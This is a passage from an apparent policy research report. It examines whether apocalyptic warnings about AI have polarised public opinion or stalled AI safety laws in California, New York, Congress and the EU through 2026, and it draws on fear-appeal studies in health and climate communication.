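Support for particular policies was less predictable. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Perhaps any speech about AI makes people think that action is needed.

Battiston and colleagues also report that the speeches reduced polarisation, which they measured with a simple index:

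polarisation = 4 × share of optimists × share of pessimists

The index is 1 if half the people are optimists and half are pessimists, and 0 if either group is empty. Before the speeches, about 16% of the participants with a definite view were optimistic about AI's effect on jobs and 52% were pessimistic, so the index was 4 × 0.16 × 0.52, or about 0.33. The researchers then calculated the index from the petitions people chose. Compared with no speech, it was 0.037 lower after the optimistic speech and 0.095 lower after the balanced one, because a larger share of the people still willing to sign picked the balanced petition. After the pessimistic speech, it was only 0.013 higher.

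The polarisation index is 1 when half a country signs the optimistic petition and half signs the pessimistic one, whether the optimists are all right-wing and the pessimists all left-wing or both camps have the same political mix. It therefore doesn't measure the kind of polarisation people have in mind when they worry about AI becoming a party issue. A more relevant result is that the speeches' effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and people on the right. This is decent evidence that a speech about AI and jobs didn't push left and right apart in 2024, at least when the speaker had no party.

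Some groups did respond to pessimism, though the averages don't show it. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people outside work, education and training. The speeches also increased polarisation in both groups. The researchers looked at many groups, so a few such results could be chance. The fall in willingness to sign after the other two speeches was clearest in the United States, at about five points for each speech, and wasn't significant in Germany or Italy taken separately.

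About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on the website, and the researchers couldn't trace those signatures back to particular speeches. The main result is therefore about intentions. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have mattered more to participants than the three-paragraph speeches.

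The biggest difficulty is applying this evidence to extinction. A speech about jobs involves obvious winners and losers, and it fits old arguments about workers and markets. Extinction has no winners, so it might divide people less, but it might divide them more if one side comes to see the idea as a pretext for regulation.

### Four sets of beliefs about AI and the economy

Another study found more potential for division. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and the quality of products. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they grouped respondents with latent class analysis, a statistical method for identifying people who answer many questions in similar ways. For instance, if people who expect AI to replace workers also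 tend to expect worse products, while those who expect it to help workers also expect lower prices, the method puts them into separate groups without using their age or party.

The method sorted people into four groups, ranging from those who thought AI would help workers and make goods cheaper and better to those who expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money, and who thought consumers would suffer too. These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who felt threatened preferred measures to slow or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans, while optimists preferred retraining and education. The beliefs also correlated with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

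Borwein and colleagues asked about economic effects and remedies, whereas the 2025 polls, in which party made almost no difference, asked how worried or excited people were. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Democrats and Republicans can be equally uneasy about AI but favor opposite policies.

The findings also probably describe opinion before AI became a campaign issue. Dolan wrote about them in July 2026, but Battiston and colleagues cite what is apparently an early version from 2024. The survey measured what people already believed but didn't test whether a politician could exploit those beliefs. Battiston and colleagues' invented politician had little success getting people to act.

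### What could have caused the split in 2026

Apocalyptic framing can't have caused the split by itself. Extinction warnings were already prominent in 2023, yet liberals and conservatives were about equally worried then, and the parties' supporters still judged AI's risks almost identically in October 2025. The warnings of 2026 reached far more people, so they may have widened a gap that had already opened. Liberals may also have believed them more readily.

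Party cues explain more of the pattern. President Trump resists slowing AI down because of China, and Rothschild reports that he raged online against "doomers" in the week after Coxon resigned. This cue could have kept conservatives' worry steady during an alarming summer and raised worry among liberals, who may trust a technology less when a president they dislike promotes it. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democratic politicians seem a less likely source of the shift, because Rothschild found that they treated AI as urgent but had no common position.

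Still, many Republicans hadn't adopted Trump's position on AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. Just 42% realised that he put innovation ahead of safety. More than half of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, a view Trump doesn't share.

Navigator Research's polls may show Republicans taking a cue from Trump. In September, 47% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48% unfavourably. By early October the figures were 54% and 39%, a 16-point rise in net favourability. Between the two polls, Trump had hosted technology executives at a summit, argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". But net favourability also rose 10 points among Americans as a whole, and 59% had heard little or nothing about the renaming.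 Republicans had been just as favourable in December 2025, so their views may simply have recovered from a brief drop caused by the frightening news of early September.

No published experiment seems to have tested apocalyptic framing against party cues. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about extinction with no party attached, and Battiston and colleagues' participants read about neither extinction nor parties. Researchers could write one warning about extinction and one about jobs, then randomly attribute each to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody. If the unattributed extinction warning moved Democrats and Republicans apart and the unattributed jobs warning didn't, the framing would be the cause of the division. If both warnings united people when unattributed but divided them when a senator was named, the cause would be the party cue. Another group could read the extinction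 warning followed by Trump's reply about China, which is roughly what happened in September.

Data centres are another possible cause. In YouGov's poll of February and March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment. That 36-point gap was four times the gap in concern about technology ending humanity. Public opposition to data centres also grew in those months, so the timing fits. But Republicans dislike data centres too, and both parties struggled with the issue before the midterm elections.

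Travis M.'s results suggest how anger about data centres' use of water and electricity could make people more afraid of extinction. People who were more concerned about one of the 16 problems tended to be more concerned about all the others, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. If liberals came to dislike AI because of data centres, their reported concern about extinction could also have risen, even if they had never read a warning about it.

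Age could also explain part of the split. In October 2025, when the parties were only two points apart, Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 rated AI's risk to society as high, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. Young adults have also grown warier since 2023, and they lean left, so some of the increase among liberals may be an increase among the young. Pollsters could check this by reporting young conservatives' answers separately.

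Attitudes to technology companies fit the same pattern as the party cues. In Navigator's October poll, 36% of respondents viewed Elon Musk favourably and 56% unfavourably, but among Republicans his favourable ratings exceeded his unfavourable ones by 31 points. Mark Zuckerberg was unpopular with Republicans, though less so than with the public overall. Most people didn't know enough about Sam Altman (65%) or Dario Amodei (83%) to have an opinion. Musk is therefore probably the best-known face of the AI industry for many liberals, and those who distrust him have a reason to fear powerful AI even if it stays under human control.

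## Whether alarm has stalled AI laws

In successive years, California's legislature passed two bills meant to prevent AI catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced both, and both covered only the most powerful models. These similarities make the bills unusually comparable. If talk of catastrophe led to the veto of SB 1047, it should have hurt SB 53's chances too.

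### California's two bills on catastrophic risk

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would also have made companies liable for harm their models caused, Michigan Public (2024) reported after the veto.

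SB 53 requires much less, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls its approach "very light-touch". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a required level of safety for models. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the law protects employees who report dangers. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

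SB 53 still dealt with catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

The votes in the table come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

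| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, May | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly, August or September | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate, final version | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Both bills lost support in the Senate between spring and the final vote, and most of the lost votes were probably Republican. Judging by a list from Plural Policy, the Senate had 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans by late August 2024, so the 30–9 vote on SB 1047 was probably close to party-line. All ten Republican senators voted for SB 53 in May 2025 (California Legislature, 2025), but that version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks in July. Later amendments softened the new rules, but eight senators opposed the final version in September.

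This looks a little like the party division that the gridlock claim predicts, but alarm about catastrophe may not have caused it. SB 1047 was already about catastrophe in the spring, when only one senator opposed it, and the senators who turned against SB 53 did so after it had gained new duties for companies. An early vote also carries little risk for a legislator, while companies lobby harder once a bill is about to become law. The division wasn't complete, since FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists at least four Assembly Republicans among the supporters of SB 53. It also didn't affect whether the bills passed, because Democrats had enough votes to pass both without any Republicans.

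Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with alarm. According to Michigan Public, he called the bill "well-intentioned" but worried that its strict requirements would burden California's companies in a global race. He also objected that it covered only the biggest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. In his veto message, which thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* reproduces in full, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

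Politicians don't always give their real reasons. SB 1047 drew a "massive amount of media and lobbying attention", according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic supported SB 53, and three of the main business groups against it said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended it.

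The friend who helped Nate Soares's side draft SB 1047, and who concluded that it should have been milder, was therefore partly right. SB 53, which did pass, required less of companies but kept its warnings about catastrophe. MIRI would take little comfort from this, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents, which is close to what MIRI said it would consider a failure.

A year also passed between Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 followed its recommendations, which gave him a respectable reason to sign. The comparison therefore can't prove that the weaker requirements made the difference, but it does show that a bill openly about catastrophe could become law with very little opposition.

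### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, where Republicans split roughly evenly. The bill required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

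Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, signed the bill that December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Again, nearly all legislators accepted a bill about mass death, and a governor from the majority party weakened it. The sponsors had already won the votes when they had to bargain over how much the law would require of companies.

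### The 99–1 vote against a ban on state laws

In summer 2025 the Senate took up a Republican budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which would have stopped states from enforcing such laws. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records. They then split almost entirely by party over the rest of the bill, which passed 51–50 with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

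Opponents of the moratorium mostly cited concrete harms. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, spoke of robocalls and deepfakes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said the moratorium could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing it, as did a group of parents whose children had died because of online harms.

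This is the best evidence from Congress that concrete-harm framing unites the parties, but senators also had other reasons to agree. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans liked their own states' laws, and others feared that the ban would cost their states grants for internet access. The senators also had only to leave existing laws in place, which is much easier than agreeing on a new one.

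Senators also agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and that Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Newsom and left-wing groups, among others. Cruz didn't mention the Republican officials who had opposed the moratorium.

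President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025, when he directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which does not concern the risk of extinction.

### Chatbot laws and children

If concrete harms make laws easier to pass, bills about chatbots and children should be especially likely to pass. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

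Supporters of the law cited specific deaths. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for it. Both chambers passed it with few votes against, and Newsom signed it in October.

But on the same day Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill with the same purpose. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He worried that it might amount to a ban on children using the products at all. He thus treated child safety much as he treated catastrophe, signing a bill that companies could accept and vetoing one that could have kept a product off the market. Two pairs of bills and one governor are a small sample, but in both pairs the strictness of the bill, rather than the kind of harm, predicts the outcome.

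Concrete bills have a mixed record in Congress as well. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, passed the House by 409–2 and became law in May 2025. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required social media companies to protect children from harms such as bullying and eating disorders, passed the Senate by 91–3 in July 2024. The House never voted on it, even though it had a sympathetic cause and support from both parties, and was promoted without apocalyptic framing.

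### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The broadest safety bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Much like SB 53, it would make large developers publish frameworks for their most capable models that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

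Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September made Congress pay attention. One House Democrat told Axios, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Cruz, who had called the risk "scary as hell", was by then working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. People close to the talks said the resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

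An extinction warning seems to have pushed senior senators of both parties to work together, which is almost the opposite of what the gridlock claim predicts. The warning was not the only cause, because the bill builds on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz's involvement is more surprising, because a year earlier he had tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. He now chaired the committee that would consider the bill, and said the question was whether the two parties could agree.

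Other members of Congress had bipartisan bills. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a "kill switch" for powerful models and a government power to order shutdowns. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a larger AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible", so he planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects.

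President Trump's reaction was consistent with the gridlock claim. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves.

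These objections to the alarm itself, made on record by powerful people, are the strongest evidence that apocalyptic framing has hurt legislation. But Trump had already opposed state regulation of discrimination by algorithms, a present harm that people don't generally describe in apocalyptic terms, so the apocalyptic warnings probably gave him a new argument for a position he already held. Johnson also gave a reason unrelated to tone, saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Their fellow Republican Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to take the lead in setting rules.

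### A ban on superintelligence and Anthropic's draft

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the bill closest to what the most alarmed campaigners want. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, and some violations could carry 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that was struggling to agree on much weaker rules.

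The Sanders bill could have hurt moderate bills by making all AI regulation look extreme, or helped them by making mandatory testing look modest. Roll Call had found eight days earlier that no bill had enough support, which counts against the first possibility.

Anthropic, whose staff had issued some of the most alarming warnings, circulated a fairly mild bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Both sides of this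 dispute took catastrophe seriously but disagreed about how much power the law should give the government.

### After the November midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, but it's unclear how much AI contributed. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that it was rarely the main issue. Smith's description fits the polls better, since few voters named AI as a priority.

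In December the main safety proposals were still in committee or in negotiation. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, the Sanders–Casar bill and the others will have to reintroduce them in January if they haven't passed by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected "an intense time for AI legislation" and said he would press for strong guardrails in Washington and the states. He was open to a verifiable pause that included China, but thought one unlikely.

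The presidential veto remains the biggest obstacle despite the new majority. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any law will have to survive one. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans. Londono, who favours light regulation, expects the threat of a veto to produce a modest law.

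Some members of Congress are preparing for a compromise. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, joined Moran to start the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. Whitesides complained that the debate too often becomes a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, jointly urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

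### Lobbying, China, state powers and slowness

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws probably explains more of the deadlock in Congress than alarm does. Companies want one national rule instead of fifty, and many Republicans agree. Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The Obernolte–Trahan bill lost the support of some Democrats and safety advocates over this issue, and Anthropic's draft met the same objection. Most of the objectors wanted stronger regulation, so reducing their fear of extinction would hardly have won their support.

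Rivalry with China is a more general obstacle. Johnson cited it against a moratorium, and Newsom mentioned the global race when he vetoed SB 1047. The argument is strongest against a pause, since a rival could overtake a country that stopped, and much weaker against publishing a safety plan, which takes a company little time. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that the United States could do the same with China. If fear of falling behind prevents a pause, a credible agreement with China might help, but softer language about AI won't help much.

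The effect of political spending on AI laws is harder to assess. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favours light national regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want safeguards. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, thinks Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

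That may be too cynical, since companies also opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law, though only after legislators had weakened them. Lobbying may therefore be better at shaping laws than at preventing them. To know how much the money mattered, researchers would need to compare the votes of similar legislators who did and didn't receive it.

Low salience and the ordinary slowness of Congress could explain the delay in passing AI laws, even if nobody is obstructing them. Lawmakers usually put budget deadlines ahead of an issue that few voters rank first. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch a week after Coxon resigned, according to Roll Call. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he saw no solution close to a vote, and cited the tight timetable and other priorities. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under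 pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that the way forward was slow.

Even complaints about electricity bills, a concrete and everyday harm, were making little progress. In the Senate's last week before the elections, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

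### The votes that would show alarm causing deadlock

The following invented case would be good evidence that apocalyptic framing had caused a deadlock over an AI bill. A bill requiring safety tests for AI passes a committee by 20–4 in spring, and a wave of extinction warnings follows in summer. In autumn the unchanged bill fails on the floor, with nearly all Democrats for it and nearly all Republicans against. Several members who switched sides say they did so because the warnings were hysterical. Meanwhile, a bill with the same tests passes easily because its sponsors present it as protection against hackers.

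No case since 2023 comes close to showing that alarm has stalled an AI law. State legislatures passed bills about AI catastrophe by large majorities, and governors of the sponsors' own party vetoed or weakened them. In Congress, none of the main bipartisan safety bills had reached a floor vote by mid-September 2026, so there was no bipartisan majority to lose. After that month's warnings, senators of the two parties cooperated more.

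Still, vote counts would not show whether the president's mockery helped keep AI bills off the floor in 2026. Leaders often avoid a vote on a bill that would divide their party, and a president's mockery can make Republicans reluctant to support one in public. The public explanations don't suggest that this was the main reason, because Thune, Barrasso and Cruz talked about support, time and bipartisan agreement. But few Republican leaders would admit that they were afraid of the president. A better test will come in 2027 if Democrats bring a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's to a vote. It would be worth interviewing any Republicans who supported such rules before September 2026 and then vote against them.

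### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union passed a much broader law despite hearing the same warnings. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing. During the alarm of 2023, legislators added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

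The European system makes AI laws easier to pass. The Commission drafts them, coalitions of several parties are normal in the Parliament, and no president can veto them. American legislators faced much the same warnings but work within different institutions, which probably explains a good part of the difference in outcomes.

Europe's later retreat also had causes other than talk of extinction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that compliance was costing European businesses too much. The delay applied to rules about concrete harms and left in place the duties on the most powerful models, which had taken effect in August 2025.

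## Research on fear messages about health, climate and nuclear war

Researchers have tested frightening messages about AI for only a few years, mostly by questioning people minutes after they read a short text. They have studied frightening messages about disease, drunk driving and tooth decay since the 1950s, and some of those studies checked weeks later whether people had changed their behaviour. This much broader research is useful here only if people respond to AI roughly as they do to those dangers.

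### Why frightened people sometimes look away

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a leading explanation of when fear appeals work, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a person responds to a warning:

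1. The person judges the threat: how severe it is, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, fear prompts them to judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen.
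4. If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that someone is manipulating them.

People switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear at what Witte calls the critical point. If they have moderate confidence in the remedy, a more frightening message works better up to that point and then suddenly works worse. If they have no confidence in it, any serious threat takes them past the critical point.

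Warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, failed at the first step. In 1988 American health officials advised testing some 80 million homes. The tests were cheap and simple, but most people did not respond, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. Witte classes fallout from nuclear weapons, by contrast, as high in threat and low in efficacy. Extinction by AI would presumably be in the same class, at least for most people. If so, the model predicts much the same response that Joe Buccino described when he argued that catastrophic language makes citizens feel helpless.

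However, the model fits political dangers badly. Witte lists angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial and avoidance. But protesting may be the only way those people can get the reactor closed. The model works best for dangers that individuals can avert by themselves. A researcher who applied it strictly to AI could count a march on Parliament as evidence that a message had failed.

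### What hundreds of fear experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or no message, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

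The frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect that was fairly consistent across topics. At that size, about 61% of the people who saw a frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. This supports part of Witte's model, since efficacy made fear more persuasive. But messages without such a statement still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommended action or audience for which fear backfired, although it did backfire in individual experiments, sometimes badly. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

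Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two parts of efficacy separately. Messages had an average effect of 0.35 if they said that the recommended action works and 0.18 if they didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action, or that it was easy, made no detectable difference (0.29 compared with 0.31). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the comparison is between experiments that also differed in other ways. Only one experiment varied the two kinds of reassurance independently.

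Researchers know much less about behaviour. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Only six qualified, and in them a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence combined | Outcomes | Average effect | Environmental and social topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
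| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions, behaviour | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 with high efficacy, none with low | – |

The last column is the most relevant to AI, because most of the other topics concern personal health. Its two figures differ a lot. One likely reason is that Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes, and frightening people about a public problem may change what they think of it more than what they intend to do about it. But this explanation is uncertain, because each figure comes from only about a dozen samples and the two teams didn't include all the same experiments.

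Research on vaccines has had similar results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

Specialists still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents of fear appeals think such messages work only in very rare cases and otherwise make people defensive. An older meta-analysis, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), partly supports them. It found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A message can make someone defensive and still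 leave them slightly more worried, so both sides may be right about the same reader.

### Dire messages about climate change

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire climate warnings backfire with people who believe the world is just. Someone who believes that people generally get what they deserve may find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for their parents' emissions, and denying climate change would let them keep that belief.

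In one experiment, 97 students read a news article about global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The hopeful ending reduced scepticism, while the dire ending increased it among students who had earlier expressed strong belief in a just world. In a second experiment, 45 adults unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched alarming climate videos. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

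The idea is plausible, but samples of 97 and 45 people are small for detecting an effect that appears only in some people, and the effects of subtle cues, such as unscrambling sentences, have often failed to replicate. The experiments suggest that dire messages backfire with people who believe in a just world, not with everyone, though they are often cited as evidence of a broader effect.

Vlasceanu, Doell and many colleagues, including Willer, ran a far larger experiment on a related question, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to make people feel negative emotions. The others included writing a letter to a child of the next generation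 and reading about the scientific consensus.

The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants had to pick out certain numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

The gloomy messages raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and they raised it even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But they reduced the number of trees people planted. They also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. On average, none of the eleven interventions reduced belief in climate change, which counts against the broad claim that dire messages cause denial. This result doesn't refute Feinberg and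 Willer's finding, because the experiment didn't single out people who believe in a just world.

The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so planting may have fallen because people who had already spent several minutes on a survey didn't want to spend more picking out numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase planting, though some negative effects remained. They also suggest that vivid consequences made one person's trees seem futile, which is close to what Witte's model would predict. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

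Jacob Coxon's thread similarly reached a huge audience but led to little visible action. The climate experiment makes it more plausible that alarm spreads a message better than it gets people to work on the problem. Sharing a post can still help, because a legislator may notice a subject that many people are discussing.

The fall in policy support among doubters matters more for the claim that alarm divides people. If a gloomy message lowers doubters' support for a policy without changing convinced people's support, it widens the gap between the two groups. That would become a gap between parties if most doubters belonged to one party, as they do in the United States. However, Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated participants' prior beliefs instead of asking about them, so the exact level of belief at which the message started to backfire is uncertain.

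### What divided Americans over climate

Climate change became a partisan issue over about a decade. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for a climate treaty in autumn 1997, one of the first events that could have opened the partisan gap on climate. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. People seem to have responded to who was speaking as well as to the message.

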